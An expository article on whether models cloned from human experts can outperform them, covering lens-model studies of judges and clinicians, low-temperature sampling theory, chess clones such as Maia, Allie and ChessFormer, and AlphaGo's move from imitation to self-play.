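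Without assistance, people were off by an average of 16.1 degrees Fahrenheit, and the curves reduced this by 0.75 degrees. Assistance reduced the average error to 12.7 degrees, and fitting curves to the assisted answers reduced it by another 0.63 degrees. The curves helped most in the Southern Hemisphere, where people did worst, and had no clear effect for American cities.

These participants were not climate experts, and the clones' only input was the month. Averaging each person's estimates for the months before and after worked about as well as the curve, so the gain came mainly from smoothing out uneven guesses. New information improved the answers over four times as much as consistency did. Smoothing also can't correct the estimates of someone who forgets that July is winter in Sydney, because a smooth curve through them would still have the warm and cold months reversed.

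### Errors that consistency preserves

In the lens model, removing noise raises *R*ₛ to 1 but does not change *G*. If an expert gives a cue too much weight, the clone does the same in every case.

Armstrong describes an early example from American agriculture. In 1917 a researcher named Hughes asked experienced judges to forecast the harvest by rating 500 ears of corn. An equation closely reproduced their ratings, but its results correlated only weakly with the actual yield. The equation showed that the judges gave too much weight to the length of the ear. The judges also agreed substantially with one another, so asking more of them would not have exposed the error.

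Psychiatrists made a similar mistake in a 1984 study of 40 newly admitted patients. Fifteen psychiatrists predicted which patients would become violent within a week, and their predictions correlated with how suspicious a patient seemed (0.49). Suspiciousness was practically unrelated to the assaults that followed (−0.03). A clone of one of these psychiatrists would raise its forecast for every suspicious patient.

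A clone that makes such a mistake can still do better overall. Kaufmann and Wittmann include a closely related study in which 30 psychologists and psychiatrists predicted violence by 40 patients. Replacing these experts with their clones produced an average gain of 0.06. A clone can thus exceed its expert while sharing the expert's false beliefs, if removing the expert's noise helps more than losing anything useful hurts.

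A copy can also do worse than its expert. In the Israeli military, interviewers rated 26,197 conscripts on several traits and on their overall chance of success. Researchers compared the overall ratings from the interviewers and their clones with records of desertion and other disciplinary trouble. The interviewers' ratings had a validity of 0.230, and the clones' ratings had a validity of 0.216. Armstrong attributes the loss partly to the interviewers' preference for independence, which one would not expect to prevent disciplinary trouble. The clones applied that preference without exception. However, an independent soldier may succeed in ways that a disciplinary record does not show.

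Sometimes an expert's overall judgment has almost no predictive value for a copy to improve on. In the Hodgkin's disease study mentioned earlier, the pathologists rated severity and also described features of the biopsy slides. Dawes reports that the severity ratings had almost no correlation with how long the 193 patients lived, and Kaufmann and Wittmann find that clones did no better (−0.01). But the features did predict survival when a regression weighted them using the actual survival times. So the pathologists had recorded useful information that neither they nor their clones combined well, and learning how to combine it required data on the patients' survival.

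### Cues that the equation cannot see

Most of these studies gave people only information that an equation could also use. A psychologist who meets a patient may notice things that no test profile contains. Dawes therefore claims only that he knew of no study in which clinical judgment beat a statistical formula when both used the same codable information. Meehl's example of what a formula can miss was a broken leg. Similarly, an equation that predicts races from horses' past records can't account for a horse being visibly lame. Armstrong thinks clones should be weak in such cases, although he knew of no research that had found this to be a serious problem.

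Extra information can also mislead the expert. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) studied New York City judges who decide whether defendants go free or stay in jail before trial. Under state law, the judges are supposed to consider only the risk that a defendant will not return to court. The researchers trained one algorithm to predict which defendants would fail to appear, and another to predict what the judges would decide. The second algorithm, the "predicted judge", used the case file but no information about who later failed to appear, so it is a clone, though its main version copies many judges at once.

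A fair test was difficult because nobody knows whether a jailed defendant would have returned to court. The researchers started with defendants released by the most lenient fifth of judges, since their behavior was known. They then used the predicted judge to select more of these defendants for jail, starting with those judges were most likely to jail, and compared the results with those of stricter judges.

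In the working-paper version of *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, the next most lenient fifth of judges jailed an additional 6.6 percent of defendants and reduced failures to appear by 9.9 percent. The predicted judge could match that reduction by jailing an additional 4.7 percent. If it jailed as many people as these judges did, failures to appear would fall by 13.4 percent.

Pooling many judges could explain this advantage, since it averages out their quirks. To rule that out, the researchers trained separate algorithms on individual judges who had each heard at least 5,000 cases. Each of these clones also did better than the groups of stricter judges it was compared with. This is strong evidence that copying one person can be enough, but unlike Goldberg, the researchers did not report whether each clone beat the judge it was copied from.

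They suspect that judges give too much weight to things the file leaves out, such as a defendant's demeanor in the courtroom. Some of this error may be consistent rather than random. A judge who distrusts everyone who avoids eye contact makes the same mistake each time, but a clone trained only on the file cannot learn it. Missing information can therefore help the clone of a judge who reads too much into a face, though it would hurt the clone of a therapist who listens to a client's voice. The builder cannot tell from the expert's decisions alone whether the missing information helps or hurts the clone.

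A clone can, however, learn its expert's mistakes wherever they depend on facts recorded in the file. The researchers found that judges gave too little weight to prior criminal records. The predicted judge achieved only about half the improvement of the algorithm trained on defendants' actual behavior. The Jerusalem Post describes another study of New York bail decisions, in which the average judge made systematic prediction mistakes about roughly 30 percent of defendants.

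## Does a neural network need many experts to exceed them?

An equation fitted to an expert's judgments leaves out the expert's noise, but a neural network trained by behavioral cloning copies that noise. If the network samples from the probabilities it learned, it does no better on average than its best expert. Zhang and colleagues proved that lowering the sampling temperature can let the network exceed its best expert, and that a single expert is enough if that expert's mistakes are random in a particular way.

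As a formula, the temperature adjustment described earlier changes the probability of action *y* from *p*(*y*) to

*p*(*y*)^(1/*T*) / Σ *p*(*z*)^(1/*T*),

where the sum runs over all available actions *z*. An action that is twice as likely as another at a temperature of 1 is four times as likely at 0.5 and 1,024 times as likely at 0.1. Zhang and colleagues print a slightly different formula, which would not return the original probabilities at a temperature of 1, but the two formulas agree near zero, so their proofs hold for either.

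Lowering the temperature works like a vote. Suppose 100 experts each choose a move in the same position, and 40 choose A, 35 choose B and 25 choose C. A network trained on these choices gives the moves probabilities of 40, 35 and 25 percent. Sampling with those probabilities is like asking one expert at random, while sampling at a temperature near zero almost always picks A. Zhang and colleagues call this a majority vote, although A needs only the most votes, not more than half. In a clone of one person, the votes are that person's own choices in the same position, or in positions that the network treats as similar.

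Their Proposition 2 shows that a clone beats every expert at all sufficiently low temperatures if and only if always choosing the clone's most probable answer would beat them. As the temperature falls, the clone's average reward approaches the reward of that strategy, so if the strategy beats the best expert, the clone does too below some temperature. For a clone of one person, this means that making the person's most common choice in each situation must earn more, averaged over all situations, than the person does.

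### One expert with random errors

Proposition 3 describes an expert who takes the best action with probability 1 − ρ and otherwise picks at random from all *n* available actions, including the best one. If only one action is best, the expert takes it with probability 1 − ρ + ρ/*n* and takes each of the others with probability ρ/*n*. The best action is therefore the most probable one whenever ρ is below 1, and a clone at a low enough temperature exceeds the expert.

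Suppose a chess player with ten legal moves picks the best one 70 percent of the time and moves at random the other 30 percent. A tenth of his random moves are also the best move, so he plays it 73 percent of the time overall and each other move 3 percent. A clone that samples at a temperature of 1 does the same. At a temperature of 0.5, the clone plays the best move 98.5 percent of the time, and near zero it always does. Even a player who moved at random 90 percent of the time would be good enough to copy, because he would play the best move 19 percent of the time and each other move only 9 percent.

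Zhang and colleagues assume unlimited data. A real player meets most positions only once, so a clone has to pool similar positions to work out which move the player favors. Neural networks can do this well, at least with images. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (2017), networks learned to recognize handwritten digits from data with 20 random labels for every clean one. This also worked when the wrong labels were concentrated on particular digits, as long as the correct label remained at least slightly more likely than any other.

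### When the favorite choice is wrong

Now suppose the same player has a bad habit. In some positions, he plays a tempting wrong move 60 percent of the time and the right move 40 percent. A clone with a temperature near zero plays the wrong move every time in these positions. If such positions make up 10 percent of the total, the player finds the right move 0.9 × 73 + 0.1 × 40 = 69.7 percent of the time, and the clone finds it 90 percent of the time. The table shows what happens as these positions become more common.

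| Positions affected by the habit | Player | Clone, temperature 0.5 | Clone, temperature near 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 73% | 99% | 100% |
| 10% | 70% | 92% | 90% |
| 40% | 60% | 71% | 60% |
| 60% | 53% | 58% | 40% |
| 80% | 47% | 44% | 20% |

The near-zero clone loses its lead once the habit affects about 40 percent of positions. The clone at temperature 0.5 stays ahead until about 73 percent, and it is slightly better than the near-zero clone even when the habit affects only 10 percent. A moderate temperature nearly eliminates the moves that the player makes 3 percent of the time, but it leaves the clone some chance of playing a right move that he makes 40 percent of the time.

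The clone falls behind only because the player sometimes avoids his usual mistake. If he always played the wrong move, both would fail in those positions, and the clone would keep its advantage in the rest. So a low-temperature clone is hurt most by the errors its expert makes usually but not always.

More games from the same player would not correct the habit. *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) proves a similar result for language models that answer a question many times and take a vote. If a wrong answer is more probable than the right one, the chance that the right answer wins approaches zero as the number of votes grows. *Odds Law* (2026) extends this to voters who share causes of error, such as the same training or blind spots. As more of them vote, the vote's error rate approaches the proportion of situations in which those shared causes make each voter more likely to be wrong than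 right. For the player with a bad habit in 10 percent of positions, that limit is 10 percent.

Lowering the temperature also can't make the clone play a move that its expert never would. Zhang and colleagues likewise describe their results as the removal of errors, not as evidence that a model can devise solutions beyond a human expert's ability.

### Random errors in longer tasks

Proposition 3 concerns separate decisions, but in a game or a conversation mistakes can compound. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies this case with an expert that follows a good policy with probability 1 − η at each step and otherwise takes an action drawn from some noise distribution. The paper examines how much data a clone of this expert needs to perform as well as the good policy.

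In the worst case, the number of recorded runs a clone needs grows in proportion to 1/(1 − η)^(*H*+2), where η is the noise rate and *H* is the number of steps. With 10 percent noise, this factor is about 10 for a task of 20 steps and about 46,000 for a task of 100 steps. Only about one run in 38,000 gets through 100 steps without a noisy action, and in the hardest tasks the rest of a run is of little use after one. Chess should be easier, since a player who has just blundered still plays the rest of the game as well as he can.

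Continued access to the expert, as in DAgger, avoids the exponential growth. In the version tested, the clone always takes its most probable action while it practices, so that random choices don't lead it astray. With a related method, the number of rounds needed grows at most with the square of the number of steps.

These results assume that the builder knows how the noise behaves, which is unlikely with a human expert. For unknown noise, Sriraman and colleagues assume that the expert would always act the same way in the same situation without noise, and that the noise gives no single action a probability above ρ. Their method works if ηρ is below 1 − η. Noise can produce a particular wrong action at most ηρ of the time, and the expert takes the right action at least 1 − η of the time, so the right action must be the expert's favorite, as in Proposition 3. Without some such assumption, a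 builder who has only the expert's choices may be unable to tell which of them are mistakes.

In one experiment, a small network had to add 31 numbers and give the remainder after division by 7. Its expert was another network that wrote out the intermediate steps. The expert had a 20 percent chance of making an error at each step, and everything it wrote after its first error was random. The small network learned nothing from this expert through ordinary cloning, even after more than a million interactions, but it reached perfect accuracy with the new method.

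In a second experiment, the expert was a language model that sampled at a temperature of 4 and never solved a school mathematics problem. A smaller model trained with one version of the new method still learned to solve some of them. The student clearly exceeded its single source, but the researchers had added the noise themselves, and it didn't change which token the expert was most likely to choose. Human errors may change which choice is most likely.

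*A Stronger Teacher Within* (2026) also reports student models that slightly outperformed a single teacher model, in one case scoring 36.2 on mathematics tests to the teacher's 35.3. It attributes the gain to a training step that did more than match the teacher, so the result doesn't show what imitation alone can do.

### What more experts add

Training on several experts can remove errors that a network would copy from one expert. Suppose that in some position, two players each find the right move 40 percent of the time. The first plays one wrong move the other 60 percent of the time, and the second plays a different wrong move. A clone of either player will almost always play that player's wrong move at a low enough temperature. A network trained equally on both gives the right move a probability of 40 percent and each wrong move 30 percent. The right move is now the most likely one, so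 at a low enough temperature the network almost always plays it.

Proposition 4 covers a more extreme case, in which each expert always knows the best action in one area and acts at random everywhere else. With five experts, five areas of equal size and ten possible actions, each expert is right 20 percent of the time from knowledge and 8 percent by luck. In every situation, one expert knows the best action and the other four guess, so the best action makes up 28 percent of their combined choices and each other action makes up 8 percent. A network trained on these choices is right 28 percent of the time if its sampling temperature is left unchanged, like each expert, but near a temperature of zero it is always right.

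A model can exceed its experts even when their mistakes are not random, if the mistakes differ enough from one expert to another. Zhang and colleagues simulated five experts who sorted data into ten classes, each of whom always followed a slightly wrong rule. A model trained on labels from all five could beat the best of them when the rules varied widely and the temperature was low. A model trained on only one of these experts would have learned that expert's wrong rule.

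Errors that experts have in common limit the benefit of adding more of them. *Odds Law* gives a formula for how many independent voters a group of *n* is worth if the votes have a correlation of γ:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)γ).

If the correlation between voters is 0.1, 100 voters are equivalent to about nine independent ones, and adding more voters can never raise that number above ten. If a thousand amateurs learned the same bad opening from the same book, their majority vote might not be better than the choice of one player who knows the opening is bad.

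### Chess models trained on weaker players

To test their theory on human data, Zhang and colleagues trained several versions of ChessFormer, a network with 50 million parameters, on games from the chess website Lichess. Each version learned only from players rated up to a set limit of 1000, 1300 or 1500. The networks learned to predict the next character in the written record of a game, without being given the board, the rules or the players' ratings. The records included the result of each game, but the training did not reward moves that led to wins.

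The researchers tested each version at temperatures from 0.001 to 1.5 against Stockfish, a strong chess program, set to three of its weaker levels. At a temperature of 0.001, the versions trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached ratings of about 1500. A more exact estimate for the first version was roughly 1450, which is 450 points above the best players in its data. By the standard rating formula, a player with that advantage should score about 93 percent, so this version was far better than the players it learned from. The version trained on players rated up to 1500 did not exceed those players at any temperature.

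To see where the improvement came from, the researchers analyzed 100 games that the 1000 version played at the lowest temperature. For every move it made, they drew 100 alternatives from the same network at a temperature of 1 and had Stockfish estimate the chance of winning after each. The lower temperature raised that chance by an average of 2.15 percentage points per move. The improvement was large in relatively few positions, and in some it exceeded 5 points. A weak player may play sensibly for most of a game and then lose it with one blunder. If different players blunder in different ways, the vote removes most of their blunders.

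In Proposition 3 the favorite move is always the best one, but the network's favorite usually wasn't. At the lowest temperature, the network played Stockfish's first choice 29.6 percent of the time, compared with 22.6 percent at a temperature of 1. Lowering the temperature still improved the network's play, because an acceptable move is much better than a blunder. This makes the result more relevant to real experts than the proposition is, since few people's favorite choices are always the best ones.

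Zhang and colleagues think the 1500 version failed because its data was less diverse. They measured diversity by entropy, divided by its maximum so that it runs from 0 if everyone plays the same move in a position to 1 if all legal moves are equally common. Average entropy fell as the rating limit for players in the data rose from 1000 to 1300 to 1500. In their account, a player rated 1000 resembles a noisy player rated 1500, but a player rated 1500 does not resemble a noisy player rated 2000, because the player rated 1500 lacks knowledge. A vote among similar players can't supply that knowledge.

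This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is limited and comes from three overlapping sets of players. The researchers could measure entropy only in positions that occurred more than 100 times, which leaves out most of the middle of the game. Entropy also does not distinguish helpful from harmful disagreement. It falls when players stop making scattered mistakes, but also when they all adopt the same mistake.

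*CHSM8* (Badanin, 2026) provides some evidence against another possible explanation, that such a small network, playing without a board, cannot get much beyond 1500. Badanin trained a larger chess network on players rated 1800 or higher and played it against other models, with both sides always choosing their most probable legal move. It beat the ChessFormer trained on players up to 1500 in 163 of 200 games, drew 30 and lost 7, a lead of about 363 rating points. It led Chess-GPT, which is about the same size as ChessFormer and also processes games character by character, by only 166 points, so something other than size and format must have limited ChessFormer. The two models may have differed in their training as well as their data, however.

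Each ChessFormer learned from many players, so the experiment cannot show how much of the gain came from removing each player's own inconsistency and how much came from canceling differences between players. Lichess ratings show that the clone surpassed the players it copied, but a clone of a single 1000-rated player could improve only by removing that player's inconsistency.

Zhang and colleagues found that lower temperatures also helped several language models answer questions about passages from Wikipedia. The benefit varies by model. *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* (2026) compared thirteen models on a demanding test of academic knowledge. When the temperature rose from 0.7 to 1.3, six models lost between 17 and 38 percentage points of accuracy, while the other seven lost at most 10. Both experiments show that random sampling can make answers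 worse, but neither compared the models with the people who wrote their training data, so they don't show that removing the randomness lets a model exceed those people.

### Learning from specialists

Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, call the removal of errors by voting "skill denoising". They also describe "skill selection", in which a model learns each subject mainly from the people who know it. In a third process, "skill generalization", a model combines knowledge from different people to answer a question that none of them could answer. To test all three, they invented a world with about 25,000 people, places and other entities, linked by 54,500 facts. Simulated experts wrote about this world, and language models learned from what they wrote. Because the facts were fictional, the models could not have known them beforehand.

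In the denoising experiment, each expert knew some of the facts and held false beliefs about the rest. When 100 experts each knew only 20 percent of the facts, a model trained on their writing answered over 80 percent of the questions correctly at a temperature of zero. On a typical question, about 20 experts gave the right answer, while the other 80 were split among many wrong ones. At a temperature of 1, the model's accuracy was close to that of a single expert.

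Each of these simulated experts always gave the same answer to the same question, so a model copied from just one of them would have had no occasional errors to outvote. It would have gotten the same 20 percent of the facts right at any temperature. Denoising can work with a single expert only when that expert answers the same question differently on different occasions.

Selection does not require a low temperature. Suppose a lawyer and a doctor are each right 90 percent of the time in their own field and 50 percent of the time in the other's. On questions divided equally between law and medicine, each is right 70 percent of the time. If each writes 80 percent of the record in their own field, a network trained on that record and sampled without lowering the temperature is right 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 50 = 82 percent of the time, a case that Proposition 1 does not settle.

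Abreu and colleagues prove that a model trained on two experts, *a* and *b*, can outperform both in this way only if

average of [(*r*ₐ − *r*ᵦ) × (*g*ₐ − *g*ᵦ)] > 0.

Here *r* is how well each expert does on a question, and *g* is that expert's share of the record on it. In other words, experts must tend to write more about the questions they are better at. In the experiments, models came close to perfect accuracy even when each expert knew only 1 or 10 percent of the facts, provided there were enough experts and they wrote mostly about what they knew. One expert cannot produce this effect, however well he chooses his subjects, because the record contains no one better to learn from.

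To test generalization, the researchers asked questions that required two facts known to different experts, such as which award the screenwriter of a certain film had received. The training data included 80,000 two-step questions, but for each one a single expert knew both facts. The model answered 34 percent of the new questions correctly, compared with 20 percent for guessing common answers. When it could write down the intermediate fact first, it answered over 60 percent correctly.

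Abreu and colleagues attribute this to neural networks' tendency to learn simple solutions. Once there are enough pairs, a network has less to store if it learns single facts and a rule for linking them than if it memorizes every pair. The rule also works for pairs that no expert put together.

A clone of one of these simulated experts would have gained nothing from that rule, because each expert could already answer every question that his own facts settled. People are less thorough, and a coach may know two things for years without noticing what follows from them. A clone that had learned both might draw the conclusion. The experiment did not include experts of that kind, so it is still unknown whether a clone of one person can gain anything this way.

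## How strong are models trained on a single chess player?

Most clones of individual chess players start from Maia, a family of networks trained to imitate large groups of players. Maia's strength is the baseline for measuring how much training on one player's games adds.

### Copies of a rating band

In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020) trained nine versions of Maia, each on 12 million Lichess games between players in one 100-point rating band. The lowest band starts at 1100 and the highest at 1900. Maia predicts the next human move from the current position and the last six moves by each side, without any search. Each version predicted 51 to 53 percent of the moves in new games at the rating level where it did best. Stockfish matched at most 41 percent.

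Maia plays the move it finds most probable, which amounts to sampling at a temperature near zero. Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues report in *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine* that each version plays above the rating band it learned from. They compare Maia 1100 to a committee of 1100-rated players, whose individual mistakes tend to average out.

The size of this advantage is uncertain. Dominik Klein's book *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022) gives Maia 1100 a rating of 1487 in blitz, where each side has only a few minutes for the whole game. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (Zhang, Jacob and colleagues, 2024) estimates only 1251, based on blitz games against people rated about 1100. In slower games, Maia 1900 may have no advantage. *Arduino Team*, a blog post by the chess player mullerrj, puts its rating in those games at 1728. The evidence is thin, but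 the result makes some sense, since people can use the extra time to calculate further, which Maia can't do.

Maia, which is trained on many players' games, also copies the mistakes those players share. When a person makes a terrible blunder, such as leaving the queen to be captured, Maia predicts that move more than 25 percent of the time. Since Maia plays the move it predicts, it would make the same blunder in those positions.

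Zhang, Jacob and colleagues also built Allie, a network trained on 91 million Lichess games. It takes the players' ratings as an input so that it can imitate players of any level. They estimated the strength of several programs from 7,483 blitz games against 2,412 people.

| Program, without search | Strength against players rated about 1100 | Strength against players rated about 2500 |
|---|---|---|
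| Maia, version closest to the opponent's rating | 1251 | 2138 |
| Allie, set to the opponent's rating, temperature 1 | 1134 | 2136 |
| Allie, set to 2500, most probable move | 1799 | 2260 |

At a temperature of 1, Allie was about as strong as the weak players it imitated. When it imitated players rated 2500, it was 364 points weaker than they were. Always choosing the most probable move closed only about a third of that gap. These estimates are rough. The program in the last row had the same settings in both columns, but its estimated strength differed by 461 points depending on its opponents.

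### Copies of one amateur

In *Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess* (2022), McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues cloned 400 Lichess players by training Maia 1900 further on the games of one player at a time. The players were rated between 1000 and 2000, and each had played at least 20,000 games. On average, a clone predicted 4 to 5 percentage points more of its player's moves than the best Maia did. The researchers also cloned players with fewer games to find out how many a clone needs.

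| Games by the player | Nearest Maia | Clone of the player |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 52.7% | 49.7% |
| 5,000 | 53.2% | 55.0% |
| 10,000 | 52.8% | 55.6% |
| 20,000 | 52.4% | 56.4% |
| 40,000 | 52.8% | 58.0% |

With 1,000 games, the clone was worse than Maia, the network it started from, probably because it had memorized chance details of so few games. It needed about 5,000 games to improve on Maia.

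The clones predicted moves of every quality better than Maia did, from the best moves to serious blunders. This is direct evidence that a clone inherits its player's errors. A prediction counts as correct only if the clone's most probable move is the one the player made, so a clone that correctly predicts a blunder would also play it at a temperature near zero. Personalizing Maia shifts it from the consensus of many players toward the play of one, which brings back some of that player's mistakes.

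These mistakes are distinctive enough to identify players. The researchers took 100 games by one of the 400 players and checked which clone best predicted the moves. This identified the right player 98.3 percent of the time using all of the player's moves, and 98.9 percent using only the blunders. Random errors could not identify anyone, so many of these blunders must be habits. Some of these habits probably occur in the opening, where people repeat themselves most. When the researchers ignored the first 15 moves by each side, accuracy using all the remaining moves fell to 55 percent.

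*Learning to Imitate with Less* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) estimates that playing 5,000 games takes about 1,000 hours, and reports that fewer than 1 percent of Lichess players have played that many. The paper's system, Maia4All, needs about 20 games from a player. It first learns the styles of many players with long records. For a new player, it finds the most similar of these players, blends their styles as a starting point, and then adjusts the blend to fit the new player's games. With 20 games, it predicted players' moves with 53.2 percent accuracy, compared with 51.4 percent for the general model it started from.

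Much of what such a clone has learned comes from other people. Choosing a blend of prototypes, without further adjustment, raised accuracy by 1.6 points over a starting point based only on the player's rating. Twenty games are enough to show whom a player resembles, but they contain very few of the positions the clone will face. If the clone plays well in the other positions, that is mostly because of the prototypes and the general model.

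These experiments measured prediction, so they do not show whether a clone would beat the player it imitates. Omi, Caccia and colleagues (2025) came closer to testing this in *Generative Modeling of Individual Behavior at Scale*. They trained one network to imitate 47,864 players and gave each player a "style vector", a list of 256 numbers that adjusts the network. For 100 pairs of players, they shifted the weaker player's vector step by step toward the stronger player's. At each step, the blended clone played 1,000 games against the stronger player's clone. Its win rate rose roughly in a straight line, from a low level to about half.

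The clones therefore ranked in the same order of strength as the players they were trained on. But they played only each other, so they could all be stronger than those players, or all weaker. A simple, direct test would be to let the clone of a 1700-rated player compete on Lichess under the same time limits as the player and compare their ratings.

### Copies of one grandmaster

Personalizing has helped less with the strongest players. McIlroy-Young and colleagues did not get the same gains with grandmasters. Sogliuzzo, Rautureau and Piette (2026), in *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors*, cloned 16 famous players, including Bobby Fischer and Garry Kasparov, by adjusting a later version of Maia. Average accuracy rose only from 45.0 to 45.5 percent.

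Frisoni, Molfetta and colleagues (2026) also measured playing strength in *Mixture of Masters*. They cloned ten grandmasters, including Magnus Carlsen and Hikaru Nakamura, from collections of about 1,200 to 11,000 games with an average rating of 2,817. Every clone started from the same 50-million-parameter network, trained on Lichess games by players of all ratings. Like ChessFormer, the network works only from the written record of a game. The further training counted only the grandmaster's own moves, so that the clone would not learn his opponents' habits.

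On games held back for testing, the clones' most probable moves matched their grandmasters' moves between 45 and 50 percent of the time. The clones averaged 48.3 percent, compared with 46.3 percent for the general network. Each clone also played Stockfish at its weakest setting in ten runs of 100 games. Counting a draw as half a win, the clones scored between 57.8 and 65.6 percent, and the general network scored 54.1 percent.

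All ten clones improved on the network they came from, but they remained far weaker than the people they copied. The best clone scored 65.6 percent, which makes it about 110 points stronger than its opponent by the standard rating formula. A world-class grandmaster would win almost every game against Stockfish at that setting.

Illegal moves explain part of the gap. A clone that attempted one lost immediately, which happened in roughly 13 to 22 percent of games, depending on the clone. When the researchers forced the five best clones to choose legal moves, their average score rose from 64.1 to 77.1 percent. That is equivalent to a lead of about 210 rating points over their opponents, which still leaves the clones far weaker than the players they were trained on.

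The clones also had little data. Those trained on the fewest games scored lowest, and the smallest collection was well below the 5,000 games that an amateur's clone needed to improve on Maia. The clones' small number of parameters may also have held them back. However, doubling the size of Allie, which has seven times as many parameters, had only a small effect on its predictions, because the supply of human games limited it more than its size did.

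A grandmaster's record also omits the calculation behind each move. To estimate how much calculation adds, Zhang, Jacob and colleagues added search to Allie. Before each move, the program explored about 50 continuations on average, and more in positions where it predicted that a person would think longer. Against players rated 2500, this raised Allie's strength from 2136 to 2528. The search relied on Allie's predictions of who would win, learned from the results of human games. So the improvement required game results as well as search, but it did not require training data from players stronger than humans.

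Compounding errors probably make all of this worse. After a blunder its grandmaster would rarely make, a clone must rely mainly on what the general network learned from weaker players. Frisoni and colleagues tested the effect of illegal moves separately, but not the effects of size, data and search, so nobody knows how much each of these contributes.

They also combined the five best clones into one model. For each prediction, a small network selects two of the five at each layer and blends their outputs. The combination beat the general network by 15.0 points, while the best single clone beat it by 11.5. Similar combinations did worse when the researchers shuffled the grandmasters' games before training, so the combined model seems to have benefited from differences between the players, which a clone of one person cannot do.

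In *Amadeus*, Hanna (2026) cloned eight elite players to test whether games between the clones would resemble real games between the same people. The underlying network had learned from players of all strengths before it trained on elite games, so Hanna used the chess engine Stockfish to make up for some of the clones' weakness. For each of a clone's five most probable moves, Stockfish estimated the loss *c*, in pawns, compared with the best of the five. The program then multiplied each move's probability by *e*^(−2*c*), which made poor moves less likely, and rescaled the results.

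Suppose a clone would play a sound move 70 percent of the time and a blunder that loses a knight, worth about three pawns, the other 30 percent. The Stockfish adjustment multiplies the blunder's probability by *e*^(−6), or about 0.0025, and after rescaling the clone makes it only 0.1 percent of the time. The adjusted clone may well be stronger, but the improvement comes from Stockfish, not from the grandmaster's games. The adjustment would also remove a grandmaster's habitual mistake, which low-temperature sampling cannot do.

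### A copy of a chess engine

A chess engine can label as many positions as the available computing power allows. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) took positions from 10 million Lichess games and had Stockfish spend 50 milliseconds estimating the chance of winning after each legal move. Their dataset, ChessBench, contains about 15 billion of these estimates. They trained a network with 270 million parameters to predict the estimates. The network then played the move with the highest predicted chance of winning, without any search.

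This network reached a blitz rating of 2895 against people on Lichess, which is grandmaster level. Stockfish has no rating against people in this study, so it is fairer to compare their ratings against other programs, which were 2299 for the network and 2713 for Stockfish with the same 50 milliseconds per move. With a deficit that large, the network should score about 8 percent against Stockfish, its teacher.

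The researchers offer several reasons why the network did so much better against people than against programs. People tend to resign lost positions, while programs play on and give the network a chance to spoil its win. Programs may also punish its occasional tactical mistakes more severely, and ratings for people and programs may not be comparable. Stockfish also helped the network slightly by choosing among its top five moves when they all seemed almost certain to win.

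A human expert could not easily provide this kind of data. In a smaller version of the experiment, a network that learned only Stockfish's best move in each position solved 65.7 percent of chess puzzles, while one that learned the value of every legal move solved 83.3 percent. Most of the difference seems to come from the number of labels, since a typical position has about 30 legal moves but only one best move. A person's games are like the best-move dataset in that they give only one move per position, but that move may not be the best.

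Larger networks came closer to Stockfish, but Ruoss and colleagues do not know whether size alone would close the gap. They think this method is unlikely to produce a network much better than its teacher. They mention networks of comparable size from the Leela Chess Zero project that play better than theirs without search, but those networks learn from games that a program plays against itself, so they are not copies of Stockfish.

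### Matching moves without matching strength

Move-matching accuracy counts every move equally, but a single move can decide a game. The grandmaster games that Frisoni and colleagues collected last 91 moves on average, or about 45 for each player. Suppose a clone plays exactly like its grandmaster except that it gives away a piece on one move in a hundred. Its accuracy falls by only one percentage point, but it gives away a piece in 36 percent of its games.

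Allie shows that a model can become much stronger without becoming much better at predicting human moves. Search made it 392 rating points stronger against players rated 2500, enough to score about 90 percent against the version without search. But the share of human moves it matched rose only from 55.7 to 55.9 percent. That share is an average over players of all levels, and search improved predictions somewhat more for players rated above 2300.

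Other researchers have found that adding search makes a program play less like the people it copies. Search lowered Maia's accuracy in predicting human moves by 5 to 10 points, and it cut the accuracy of Sogliuzzo and colleagues' clones from 45.5 to 26.3 percent. However, in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021), adding search to Maia-style networks often improved both accuracy and strength. With some settings, the program won more than 90 percent of its games against the same network without search and still predicted human moves better. The result may depend on how closely the search follows the network's predictions.

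A clone's playing style can change without much effect on its results. One of Hanna's methods made the clones' choice of openings much more like that of the real players, but didn't bring their pattern of wins, draws and losses any closer. Engines that differ considerably in strength can also match human moves almost equally often, as McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg found with several versions of Stockfish.

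People who played against Allie often complained that it blundered late in the game, even though that was where it predicted human moves most accurately.

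## How did Go and chess programs pass their human teachers?

Chess programs passed the best human players without copying them. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, searched huge numbers of positions and scored them with an evaluation function its designers wrote by hand. Nobody managed to write a good enough evaluation function for Go. Go also has more moves to search, with about 250 legal moves in a typical position compared with about 35 in chess. The first program to beat a professional at Go began as a model trained to imitate human players, and its designers measured how much several of the later additions contributed.

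### From imitation to AlphaGo

*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes how Google DeepMind built this program, AlphaGo. The team started with behavioral cloning on 29.4 million positions from an online Go server, keeping a million of them for testing. The games came from players ranked 6 to 9 dan, who are mostly strong amateurs, so the network copied many people. The most accurate version predicted 57.0 percent of the moves in the test positions, compared with 44.4 percent for the best earlier result.

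Without search, the network was rated 1517 on the paper's scale. Two commercial Go programs that ranked 6 dan on the same server were rated about 1900, so the network was probably weaker than even the lowest-ranked players it copied.

The researchers then had a second copy of the network play against earlier versions of itself. Cloning had adjusted the network's weights in whatever direction raised log *p*(*a*|*s*), the log-probability of the human's move. Reinforcement learning used almost the same rule:

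change in weights ∝ *z* × gradient of log *p*(*a*|*s*).

Here *a* is the program's own move, and *z* is +1 if the program won the game and −1 if it lost. Every move in a won game becomes more likely, including the bad ones, but over 1.28 million training games, good moves turn up in more wins than bad ones.

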